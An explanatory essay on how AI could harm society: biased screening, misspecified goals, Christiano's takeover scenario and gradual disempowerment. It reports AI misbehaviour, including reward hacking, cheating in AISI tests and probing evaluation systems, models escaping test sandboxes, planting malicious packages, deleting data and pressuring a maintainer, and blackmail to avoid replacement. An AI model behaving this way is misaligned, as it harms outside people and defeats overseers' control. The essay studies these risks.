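| Some groups suffer more | Racial gaps for some jobs, and age gaps in tests of language models | The gaps point the same way in most systems |
| Rejection harms later chances | Long unemployment makes interviews less likely | AI screening makes this effect stronger |
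| Children inherit the disadvantage | No direct evidence about AI screening | Systems judge children partly by their parents' records or circumstances |

Using different models would only partly solve the problem. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, applicants were rejected by every employer much less often when employers used a variety of models than when they all used one, but still far more often than if the decisions had been independent. Creel prefers to add some randomness. If each of ten employers interviewed a random 5 per cent of the people its algorithm had rejected, 40 per cent of the people rejected by all ten algorithms would get at least one interview.

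A right of appeal could be unusually effective against a shared system, because one correction would apply everywhere, but only if the appeal reached the company that runs the system. Someone who won an appeal against a single employer would still have the same score at the others. People also have to know that an algorithm rejected them, and why, which most of the Dutch parents in the benefits scandal had little chance of finding out. Regulators could look for repeated rejections themselves if they had records from many employers. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that regulators use their investigative powers to get this data from the vendors.

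Competition gives employers a reason to hire able people whom everyone else rejects, because they are a bargain. But employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed. pymetrics trained its models on current employees, so the models could not learn from good applicants whom employers had turned away. Competition also helps only while employers need workers. If machines did most of the work, few employers would search for overlooked talent. People would then depend more on decisions about benefits, and someone whom the welfare office misjudges can't apply to a competing office.

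## How can AI that pursues the wrong goal damage a society?

The American health-care software that predicted costs instead of illness mainly harmed Black patients, but a badly chosen target can also harm nearly everyone who depends on a system. The owners of a video site may want people to enjoy the site and learn from it. Both are hard to measure, so the company trains its recommendation system to maximise viewing time, and the system ends up promoting videos that keep people watching by making them angry. A more capable system would promote more of these videos, even though nobody at the company wanted that.

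### How goals go wrong

The video site has a badly specified goal. Its system does what the developers rewarded, but they rewarded the wrong thing. A related problem is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the measure. For example, a coding model may pass a test by writing the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem.

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its developers reward the right one. Suppose they train a delivery robot in offices where the post room always has a green door. The robot earns full reward whether it has learned to find post rooms or green doors, and the developers won't know which until it enters a building where the green door leads somewhere else.

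In other cases the system serves its user well but harms other people. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 engaged in price-fixing in a business test, although the model had earlier described the practice as unethical. Price-fixing earns a company money at its customers' expense, so the company may be happy with such a model. A better measure would help the video site and more varied training would help the robot, but stopping a profitable price-fixer takes a law or a developer willing to overrule the companies that use its model.

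### Why an incomplete goal can do more harm than good

Many proxies work well at first. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to work out when they stop working. In the model, a person values several features of the world but can include only some of them in an AI system's goal. More of any feature is better, but each uses up limited resources. The system ignores the features outside its goal and continues until it has raised its own measure as far as possible.

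Suppose people care about how many patients a hospital treats, a, and how well it treats them, b. Their welfare is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each equal increase in a or b adds less than the one before. The hospital has enough resources for a and b to add up to 2, but it is badly run and both start at 0.25. Its managers then give an AI system the single goal of raising a.

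| Stage | Patients treated (a) | Quality of care (b) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.8 |
| The system has used all the idle resources | 1.75 | 0.25 | −0.8 |
| It has taken most of b | 1.97 | 0.03 | −2.8 |
| It has taken nearly all of b | 1.99 | 0.01 | −3.9 |
| Best possible division | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the differences between the welfare figures matter, not the minus signs. Three quarters of the resources are idle at the start, so the system can treat many more patients without hurting anyone. Once those are in use, it can raise a only by taking staff and time away from patients' care. When b has fallen to 0.03, people are no better off than at the start, although the hospital treats nearly eight times as many patients. The final step adds 1 per cent to the number of patients but removes two thirds of the remaining quality. Managers who looked only at a would see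 improvement at every step.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that a system with an incomplete goal will eventually push people's welfare below any given level if two conditions hold. First, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad on balance, which is usually true if everything people value has diminishing returns. Second, something people value that the goal leaves out must be able to fall far enough. In the paper's example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these they include in the goal, the overall result eventually becomes worse than the starting point.

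Without the first condition, the guarantee fails for at least some goals. If welfare in the hospital were a + b, extra patients would always make up for an equal loss of quality, and the hospital where b is 0.01 would be as good as the ideal one.

The assumption of a fixed pool of resources is restrictive, because improving one good thing often improves another. A hospital that treats patients well may have fewer of them return, which frees beds for others. Real systems also rarely push a measure to its limit, because they aren't capable enough or because somebody intervenes. The theorem therefore describes a danger but doesn't show how soon it might occur.

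It does help explain why capability matters. A system too weak to take anything from b would leave people at −0.8, much better off than they would be under a more powerful system with the same goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that propose limiting how strongly AI systems optimise, to reduce the harm from badly specified goals.

### What regular correction changes

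People usually adjust a system's goal over time. Suppose the hospital's managers check the results when the idle resources run out and tell the system to raise b instead. The system moves staff back to patient care, and if the managers stop it when a and b are both 1, welfare reaches its maximum of 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general rule is to include in the goal whatever people would currently gain most from, and to update the goal when that changes.

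The guarantee depends on how fast the system moves between checks. Moving 0.75 units from a to b gives the best division. If the system moves 1.5 units before the next check, a is 0.25, b is 1.75 and welfare is back at −0.8. If it moves 1.74 units, welfare drops to −3.9, this time because the hospital gives excellent care to very few people.

The guarantee also requires that the system not waste resources and that people remain able to see what is happening and change the goal. A wasteful system could do enormous damage for a tiny gain between two checks, so the only safe choice in the model would be to switch it off immediately.

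Another remedy is to forbid the system to change anything outside its goal. The hospital's system would then stop at −0.8. In the model, combining this rule with regular correction leads to the best possible outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that the rule would be hard to apply in practice, because nobody can list everything a system must leave alone.

### Institutions that only improve their numbers

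*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, applied this problem to whole societies and led to much of the later writing on the subject. Christiano starts from the claim that machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure. An AI system can learn to persuade voters by trying many messages and counting how many people change their minds. Training a system to help voters believe what is true is much harder, because nobody can quickly score whether it has succeeded.

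As institutions rely more on such systems, their measured results improve, but the outcomes those measures are meant to track may not. Companies increase their profits, but a growing share of the increase comes from manipulating customers and influencing regulators. Politicians pass laws that seem to solve problems. Investors who want to do good with their money get advisers who are very skilled at convincing them that they have done so. Clarke and Whittlestone's police system, which hides crimes to keep crime figures low, closely follows one of Christiano's examples.

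People notice some of these problems and fix them with better measures or new rules. But the systems become more complicated, and the people judging them increasingly depend on AI for their information. Eventually these people can't tell a real improvement from a convincing imitation. There may never be a day when most people agree that something has gone wrong, which is why Christiano calls this scenario "going out with a whimper".

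Christiano's scenario is hypothetical, and institutions have long chased bad targets without ruining society. Schools teach to the test, and hospitals find ways to shorten their official waiting lists. One reason the damage stays limited is that teachers and nurses also care about pupils and patients, so they quietly ignore the least sensible targets. An AI system trained only to meet the target would have no such reason to hold back. How far the scenario applies therefore depends on whether developers can give AI systems something like the judgment of those teachers and nurses.

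Correction could also become impossible for practical reasons. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them from reversing the change. Humans could lose influence over society this way even if no single system had a bad goal.

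Christiano's essay also describes a sudden takeover. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that had learned to seek influence would perform well because good results would bring it more responsibility. Developers might be unable to tell it apart from a system that had learned the right goal. The problem might stay hidden until a war, a large cyberattack or some other crisis disrupted normal controls. Many systems might then stop cooperating at about the same time, and people would depend on them too heavily to switch them all off. Any humans who survived would live under systems they could not correct.

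### Winning customers, votes and attention

Competition could spread bad goals even among companies that recognize the harm. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Training made the models better at attracting buyers, voters or attention, but also less honest.

| Setting | Gain from training | What else increased |
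|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | Disinformation by 22.3%, populist rhetoric by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation by 188.6%, promotion of harmful behaviour by 16.3% |

The models became more deceptive even when explicitly told to stay truthful. A seller who refused to use such a model would lose customers to sellers who did. For a company with thin margins, 6 per cent of sales could be the difference between profit and loss. Writers on AI often use the name Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for competition that makes everyone give up something they value.

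The percentages are relative changes, so they don't show how common the deception was. If 2 posts in every 100 had contained disinformation before training, a rise of 188.6 per cent would bring the number to about 6. Real buyers can punish some lies by returning a disappointing product, warning a friend or suing, but the simulated buyers couldn't. The experiment is therefore most relevant where people find it hard to check what they hear, as they often do in politics.

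### Cheating in tests

Language models also look for shortcuts when they work alone. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network while following certain rules. AISI counted any action that broke these rules as cheating. It did not tell the models to cheat.

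All five models tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates are lower bounds, because the automated monitor may have missed some cheating. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage.

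When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. This resembles Christiano's problem on a small scale, because a user who can't check the work will think the model has succeeded. UK AISI warns that cheating is especially dangerous in fields such as safety research, where success is hard to verify.

### The incidents of 2026

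In the summer of 2026, similar behaviour affected real people. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case. In all four, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

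The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one in its exercise, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model attacked outside accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. When Anthropic reran that case from different points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance.

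Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation. It had revised that view by September, after researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident piece by piece, without the rest of the task. Those copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the task. Clearer evidence barely changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, which favoured whatever let the model continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

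Between 25 and 28 July, AI models took unsanctioned actions during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safety filters, as was normal in its tests at the time. Willison quotes AISI's technical report, which counts 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two challenges. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, then created fake accounts to press the stranger to accept it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found no real-world harm.

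In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its work so far and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone and was outside the rules. With all 16, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

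Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. In many of the attacks, the model's written reasoning never considered harm to real people. In others, it relied on poor arguments. For example, Mythos 5 often concluded that the project's maintainer must be an AI because the project included instructions for AI coding assistants.

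Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may have carried over better to answering direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the model learned the wrong goal, much like the robot with the green door. Developers wanted it to avoid harming people, but it learned to recognise harm in conversation without reliably avoiding it during those tasks. Confirming this would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

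These incidents don't support Christiano's takeover scenario. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that the models had goals beyond their assigned task, worked with other AI systems or tried to hide what they had done. The models acted more like the hospital's system, which pursued a narrow goal at the expense of everything outside it.

### Are the tests too artificial?

Critics can fairly point out that these situations were unusual. The models had instructions to hack something, and the usual safeguards were off. Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026) reports that configuration errors left AISI's challenges with no apparent solution. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training and found no other cases as serious as the four it already knew about.

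The same criticism applies to a 2025 Anthropic study in which models facing replacement often blackmailed the fictional executive responsible. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, said in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the team had closed off other options until the harmful one worked best, though the models could always have accepted being replaced.

The rates from such tests are therefore a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave in an office. But the tests do show what a model may do when its task conflicts with other people's interests and nothing blocks the harmful option. Such conflicts can arise outside a laboratory, because a company may accidentally give an AI agent an impossible deadline or too much access to its systems, much as the testers made configuration errors. The incidents also affected real organisations, so models can misbehave even when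 part of the setting is real.

### Are newer models better?

Several measures have improved. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic found some evidence that additional alignment training was responsible. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues. AISI's study of cheating did not find that more capable models cheat more, which suggests that how developers train a model matters a good deal.

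The improvement is harder to interpret because newer models more often recognise that they are in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain Opus 5.5's good behaviour, and they left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it was too aware of being in a simulation. Recognising a test could also make models behave worse than they otherwise would. The newer Claude models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might have been more careful with real people.

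OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. But a September evaluation in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both can be right, since a model can improve on average but behave worse on one kind of task.

Even a model that passes every test may fail many times in use. If a model behaves well in 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. At that rate, it would fail 30,000 times a day if it performed a million similar tasks daily. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the general point that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The progress gives good reason to think that developers can reduce this behaviour, but it doesn't yet justify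 relying on a model where nobody checks its work.

### Would markets and the law correct bad goals?

Companies lose customers if their products disappoint, and they can be liable if their products hurt people. These pressures work even when nobody has specified the right goal in advance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare AI goals to contracts, since neither can cover every situation. People can still trade under incomplete contracts partly because courts can decide afterwards what was reasonable.

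Even a crude rule can prevent the worst results. Suppose a regulator closes any hospital where the quality of care falls below 0.1. The system in the example then has to stop when a is 1.9 and b is 0.1. Welfare at that point is about −1.7, which is worse than when the idle resources ran out but still well above the starting level of −2.8. The regulator only has to recognise terrible care to enforce this rule, so it doesn't need a precise measure of quality.

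This is the best of the three objections, and it probably explains why bad proxies have done limited damage so far. The objection is weaker when customers can't see the harm or when someone else suffers it. People who regret the hours they spend on a video site may still return every evening. Price-fixing is already illegal in most rich countries, but prosecutors first have to find out about it. Competition can even make things worse, as it did in El and Zou's simulations, because buyers reward a convincing lie until they discover it.

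Legal correction is also slow. The Dutch government resigned over the benefits scandal about eight years after the tax authority had introduced its risk-scoring system. If a system can do most of its damage within months, a court ruling that takes eight years comes too late to prevent it. Faster correction would require regulators who can inspect AI systems while they are running and who don't rely only on the systems themselves for information.

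## Could humans lose influence gradually, with no one in charge?

Customers, voters and courts can correct bad goals only while companies and governments have to listen to them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that companies and governments could stop having to listen without a coup, a rogue AI or even a plan. Each company, ministry and household would hand a little more work to AI because it did the work better or more cheaply, until people had little influence over the economy, culture or the state. CBS News has since covered the idea for a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026).

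### Why institutions serve people now

The argument starts from the fairly optimistic premise that today's large institutions broadly give people what they want. Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons for this. People deliberately influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because no economy or state has ever existed without it.

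AI could weaken people's economic and political influence. People who lose their wages also lose much of their power as customers. Like some oil states, a government that relies on taxing AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens.

Culture may depend on human work too. A way of life that left its followers unable to farm or raise children would soon have died out. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay responding to the paper, praises its point that culture has evolved within limits that kept people productive and therefore alive, and that those limits would no longer apply if AI made human labour obsolete. Ideas and entertainment could then spread because they held people's attention, even if they made people lonelier or less capable.

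Losses of influence in one area could also speed up losses in another. People might try to protect their jobs through politics, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising for looser rules, which would bring them more profit to spend. Anyone who refuses to automate risks losing out to those who do.

### A country where every AI obeys

An invented example shows how this could happen even if every AI system did what its user asked. An insurance company uses AI to help its clerks with claims. A rival dismisses most of its own clerks and cuts its prices by 15 per cent, so the company has to do the same. Ana, one of the clerks it dismisses, finds only occasional work.

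The finance ministry collects less income tax and more tax from data centres, which soon pay for half the budget. Ministers ask their AI adviser whether retraining clerks or subsidising electricity for data centres would bring in more revenue. The adviser correctly answers that the subsidy would.

Ana joins a campaign for retraining. Her AI assistant writes an excellent letter to her member of parliament, but 400,000 other people also send excellent letters, and the member has an AI summarise them all on one page. Newspaper editors ask their AI for articles that subscribers will finish, so they publish few about electricity subsidies. Ana also has a companion app, which she asked to be patient and funny, and by winter she would rather talk to it than go to meetings. At the next election, every large party promises policies that favour data centres, because nobody knows how else to pay for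 pensions.

Nobody in this country wanted that outcome, and no AI lied or disobeyed. Its citizens could still change course by electing a party that accepted a smaller budget. But the sacrifice required grows each year as the state's other revenue shrinks and fewer people remember how to do the work. The country becomes a dystopia only if that sacrifice grows so large that no realistic majority would accept it.

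### How strong are the pressures?

Losses of influence that reinforce each other can still level off. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence on some scale. Each point lost reduces their political influence by 0.6 points, and each point of political influence lost reduces their economic influence by another 0.5 points. The first round adds 3 points to the economic loss, the next adds 0.9, and the total settles at about 14. If both rates were 1.1 instead, each round would be about a fifth larger than the last, and only something outside the loop could stop the losses. No one has measured these rates in a real society.

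Competition also threatens companies more than countries. Ana's employer could go bankrupt within a few years if it charged 15 per cent more than its competitors for the same insurance, but countries rarely disappear because they are inefficient. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other keeps more people in charge and grows by 8 per cent. After 30 years, the second will still be more than half as large as the first. A government can also remove some of the pressure on companies with a rule that binds every competitor, such as requiring a person to review all rejected claims, though this works less well if customers can buy insurance abroad.

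Small steps can nevertheless add up to a large change in how organisations use AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #174* (2026) quotes a warning that the AI agents writing software inside companies often have access to the internet and to company secrets, and run for hours without supervision. Some companies don't even check afterwards whether an agent did anything malicious. A security engineer from 2020 would think this insane, but companies reached this point through a series of extensions that each seemed sensible. Mowshowitz adds that nearly everyone starts by ruling out some kind of access and later grants it anyway.

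### Would owners and governments lose their power too?

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, published in June 2026, Borretti argued that owning shares in AI companies won't protect people from falling into a permanent underclass. People in the AI industry who worry about this often hope that it will. Borretti assumes that AI can do all physical and mental work at least as well as people, and more cheaply. In that scenario, most workers live on welfare or marginal jobs, and a small group of owners receives the profits.

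But the owners would no longer do anything useful, because AI would run their companies as well. Their wealth would consist of legal claims that the state enforces. In a serious war, the state might want their factories and transfer the shares to itself. Seizing property now does great economic damage because people work and invest less if they expect to lose the results, but obedient AI managers would keep working as before.

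Governments would be next. Human officials sleep, know less than their AI advisers and take longer to decide, so a state at war would gain by leaving more decisions to AI. Its leaders would end up choosing from options that AI had prepared, and the AI would be able to predict their choice. Borretti compares people in this final stage to pets, who may be comfortable but can't resist their masters.

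In the essay, the owners lose their property because AI obeys whoever controls the state, which is in tension with Borretti's later doubt that a superhuman machine would be content to serve people at all. His conclusion doesn't depend on that doubt, because people who relied on perfectly loyal machines for everything would still have no means of resisting them.

Borretti also cites Dean Ball, a policy writer who joined OpenAI that month, as an example of how calmly the industry accepts this future. Ball had described the present as a "final flowering of humanity", but had also said he did not necessarily believe machines would take over. In an essay from the same month, Leicht and Ball (2026) treat the outcome as undecided and policymakers as central to it. The tax system could favour hiring a person to oversee machines or using an AI agent instead. Welfare could give displaced workers time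 to find a new place in the economy, or keep them quiet until it was too late.

#### Would states take the owners' property?

In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel's essay on capital, Zvi Mowshowitz also doubts that property rights would last. He adds that human owners might lose out even if governments respected those rights. If the law let AI systems own capital, the capital they managed would earn the best returns, and they could eventually own nearly everything.

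Past wars only partly support the prediction of outright seizure. During the Second World War, Britain taxed companies' excess profits at 100 per cent and the United States at up to 95 per cent, but both left most factories with their owners. They needed those owners and their managers to keep production going, which Borretti expects to change. Some obstacles to seizure would remain even then, because officials and generals may own shares themselves, and investors who feared seizure could build their next data centre in another country.

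David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, offers a less violent precedent in an interview with 80,000 Hours podcast host Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but they mostly missed out on the enormous new wealth it created. Kings likewise went from absolute power to ceremonial roles. Today's owners could also keep everything they have and still lose their importance. This is a milder fate than Borretti predicts, since some aristocratic families are still very rich.

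Seizure might not be bad for everyone else, either, because a government that answered to its voters could use the profits to pay them. The public would lose most if officials had already stopped depending on voters, or if AI systems were making the officials' decisions.

#### Is a human decision-maker always a disadvantage?

Speed matters far more when a government has minutes to intercept a missile than when a parliament decides on a pension law or whether to start a war. People could set the aims and limits in advance and let AI act quickly within them, which would cause little delay.

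Slow human judgment can also prevent disasters. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. The AI models that attacked real companies during tests in 2026 kept going when a careful person would have stopped. As long as such failures continue, a state that removes people from military decisions takes a serious risk, and rivals that keep people involved may do better.

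This protection would weaken if AI became more reliable than people. Borretti argues that democracies have beaten autocracies only in a world where all the leaders were human, and that a democracy of apes would still lose to a human dictator. The comparison applies well to a government whose human members must understand and approve every move, but less well to one that lets AI handle the details and keeps the right to change the AI's goals. That right is useful only if people have a source of information other than the AI they are supposed to control.

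### Slow catastrophes with more visible damage

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes institutions that could go on working, perhaps better than ever, after they have stopped serving people. Related accounts involve more disruption. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will make one another much worse, and that together they could cause or amount to a catastrophe. The harms include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents and unemployment. For example, a country might cope with an attack on its power grid or with a flood of false news, but struggle if both came at once and people didn't know which emergency instructions to believe.

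Bales assumes that many governments and companies still share power, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI agent tries to acquire unlimited resources, so the model doesn't require superintelligence or a single winner. Bales deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and leaves out possibilities such as AI helping cyber defence more than attack. The model can show that such a crisis is plausible enough to study, which is Bales's only aim, but not how likely one is.

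The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has described a similar build-up of harms, which she calls accumulative risk. Her scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and rights violations. According to Jedlička's summary in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), these harms slowly wear down society's ability to recover and end in irreversible collapse. A collapse would be hard to miss, but in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, services may improve while people's influence shrinks, so there may never be an obvious moment to intervene.

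### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for including mainly feedback that makes things worse. Societies also resist changes they dislike. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI already includes hunger strikes, union strikes and attempts to corrupt training data. Many of the workers at risk this time are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

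Such reactions could change the result considerably. In the earlier arithmetic, suppose that each point of economic influence people lost made them more active in politics and gained them 0.6 points of political influence. Their economic loss would then settle at about 8 points instead of 14.

Countries will probably also follow different paths. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections and welfare systems may help it cope with job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy lets it restrict AI more directly. People may also respond to the same technology in opposite ways. Some might defend AI because they earn their living from it or are attached to it. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and co-authors in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak. Others might rebel because they feel AI limits their freedom.

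The essay's main proposal is to distinguish a technological singularity, a sudden leap in AI's abilities, from a social singularity. In a social singularity, people expect such a leap and react so strongly that they change how AI develops, perhaps before the leap happens. A widely believed prediction that humans will be disempowered could therefore help prevent that outcome.

This is a convincing case against a smooth, worldwide decline, but it is less reassuring than it may seem. Resistance can fail, as the Luddites' did, and it is likely to achieve most while people can still withhold something valuable. American screenwriters won protection against some uses of AI in 2023, after a 148-day strike, because studios still needed them to write. Shorter working hours and public pensions also came while employers and governments still needed people. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could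 strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any unrest.

### Could loyal AI protect its users?

People could use AI themselves to resist this gradual loss of influence. Ana's country drifted partly because nobody had time to follow every budget decision. An honest AI adviser could warn each citizen that the state was becoming dependent on data centres, explain who gained from it and help citizens draft a better law.

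Advice alone doesn't remove the competitive pressure, however. Suppose two insurers each earn 10 if both keep their clerks and 6 if both automate. If only one automates, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. An adviser loyal to either company will recommend automating regardless of what the rival does, so both will end up with 6. Two loyal advisers might negotiate an agreement to keep the clerks, but somebody would have to enforce it, and competition law might forbid it.

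Loyal AI is therefore most useful if it makes collective agreements easier and people still control the institutions that enforce them. The objection is a good reason to expect citizens to notice the danger sooner than Kulveit and colleagues fear. But citizens might still disagree about what to do, especially if those who gain from automation have AI advisers too.

### What researchers have measured

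The most direct evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort users' view of reality, replace their values or lead them to act against those values. Some users, for instance, let Claude write entire personal messages and apparently sent them unchanged.

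Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Cases with some potential for disempowerment became more frequent over time, and users tended to rate these conversations more highly than others. A company that trained its model to please users could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to.

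At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in a thousand would mean 100,000 severe cases daily. But the study measured the potential for harm, not what happened to people afterwards. A person relying on a chatbot in a quarrel with a partner is also very different from a population being unable to influence its government. Douglas and Duvenaud also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the study tests only a small part of that paper's argument.

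Workplaces provide a little more evidence. Mowshowitz reports Anthropic's claim that an internal version of its Claude Tag assistant writes 65 per cent of its product team's code. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports an MIT study of more than 20 companies, which found employees moving into supervisory roles. The article describes the wider loss of influence as a possibility, not something that has been measured.

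Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, culture and government activity. A high share would not by itself show that people had lost control, because delegating work can increase a person's power as well as reduce it. A manager with a hundred capable assistants usually has more influence than one who does everything alone.

It is also unclear what normal human influence looks like. Even now, a majority of citizens in a democracy can't simply order a company to shut down a data centre, because the law protects the company. It might be more informative to test whether people can still reverse a decision once they have lawfully agreed to do so, and how difficult that is. For example, a ministry could run one of its offices without AI for a week each year. If the exercise required more staff and caused longer delays each time, the ministry would have early evidence of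 a dependence on AI that it couldn't detect from usage figures alone.

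## Do remedies for one danger make another worse?

A ministry that practised working without AI would need extra staff and face delays. Other remedies have a worse drawback, because they reduce one danger but increase another. Research on making AI obey its owner is the clearest case. If it fails and machines take control, taxes and public funds may achieve little, since nobody could enforce a tax law against them. In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, Karnofsky writes that his other concerns, including power imbalances, seem irrelevant if that happens. If the research succeeds, whoever owns the AI gains workers, officials and guards that never refuse an order.

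Making AI systems obedient can also make bias harder to correct, because a system that keeps sending police patrols to the wrong streets may have replaced the officers who would have noticed the mistake.

### Aligned with whom?

The forum post *The perpetual technological cage* argues that AI aligned with its developers could leave everyone else unprotected. American or Chinese developers who kept a superintelligent system under control could still use it to confine the rest of humanity.

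Suppose an AI system runs a country's electricity grid, and a cold winter leaves the country 10 per cent short of power. If a firm controls the system and tells it to earn as much as possible, it sells to whoever pays most, so data centres stay on while poor districts lose power. If the government controls it and wants to win the next election, the system cuts power to opposition districts, and official notices give maintenance as the reason. If an elected assembly sets the rule after a public debate, hospitals stay on and the districts take turns losing power, each for about two and a half hours a day.

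The system is equally capable and obedient in all three cases, and would pass a test of whether it follows its holder's wishes. The cases differ in who can object. The firm's customers need a regulator, and the government's opponents need courts and newspapers that the government doesn't control. Public control has its own weaknesses. A majority could vote to leave an unpopular minority without electricity, and an assembly can't meet every time a power line fails, so it has to delegate most decisions.

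Giving everyone an obedient AI system would prevent one owner from dominating everyone else, but *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that rival owners would each have a reason to strike first. If each owner had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of starting a devastating attack, the yearly risk of at least one attack would be about 5 per cent with five owners and 63 per cent with a hundred. Good defences could make that risk much smaller. The world has so far survived a similar standoff with nuclear weapons, but only nine states have them.

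### Keeping the strongest models from most people

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes the choice as one between control and distribution. He accepts some restrictions but wants them "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks". He thinks a future controlled by AI or a few unelected people would be bad even if everyone were well off.

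Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because it makes bugs easy to fix and could give a small hospital the equivalent of a round-the-clock security team. Keeping good models from that hospital could make it less safe. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he sees restrictions on what models will answer as a way to allow time for other defences, such as faster vaccines and the screening of DNA orders.

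Restricted releases like Anthropic's Project Glasswing can also give maintainers time to fix flaws before attackers get similar models, as *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* explains. If the maintainers of critical software fixed 10 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, a six-month head start would let them fix about 47 per cent of the original flaws. Everyone who installed the updates would benefit, including people who never used the model.

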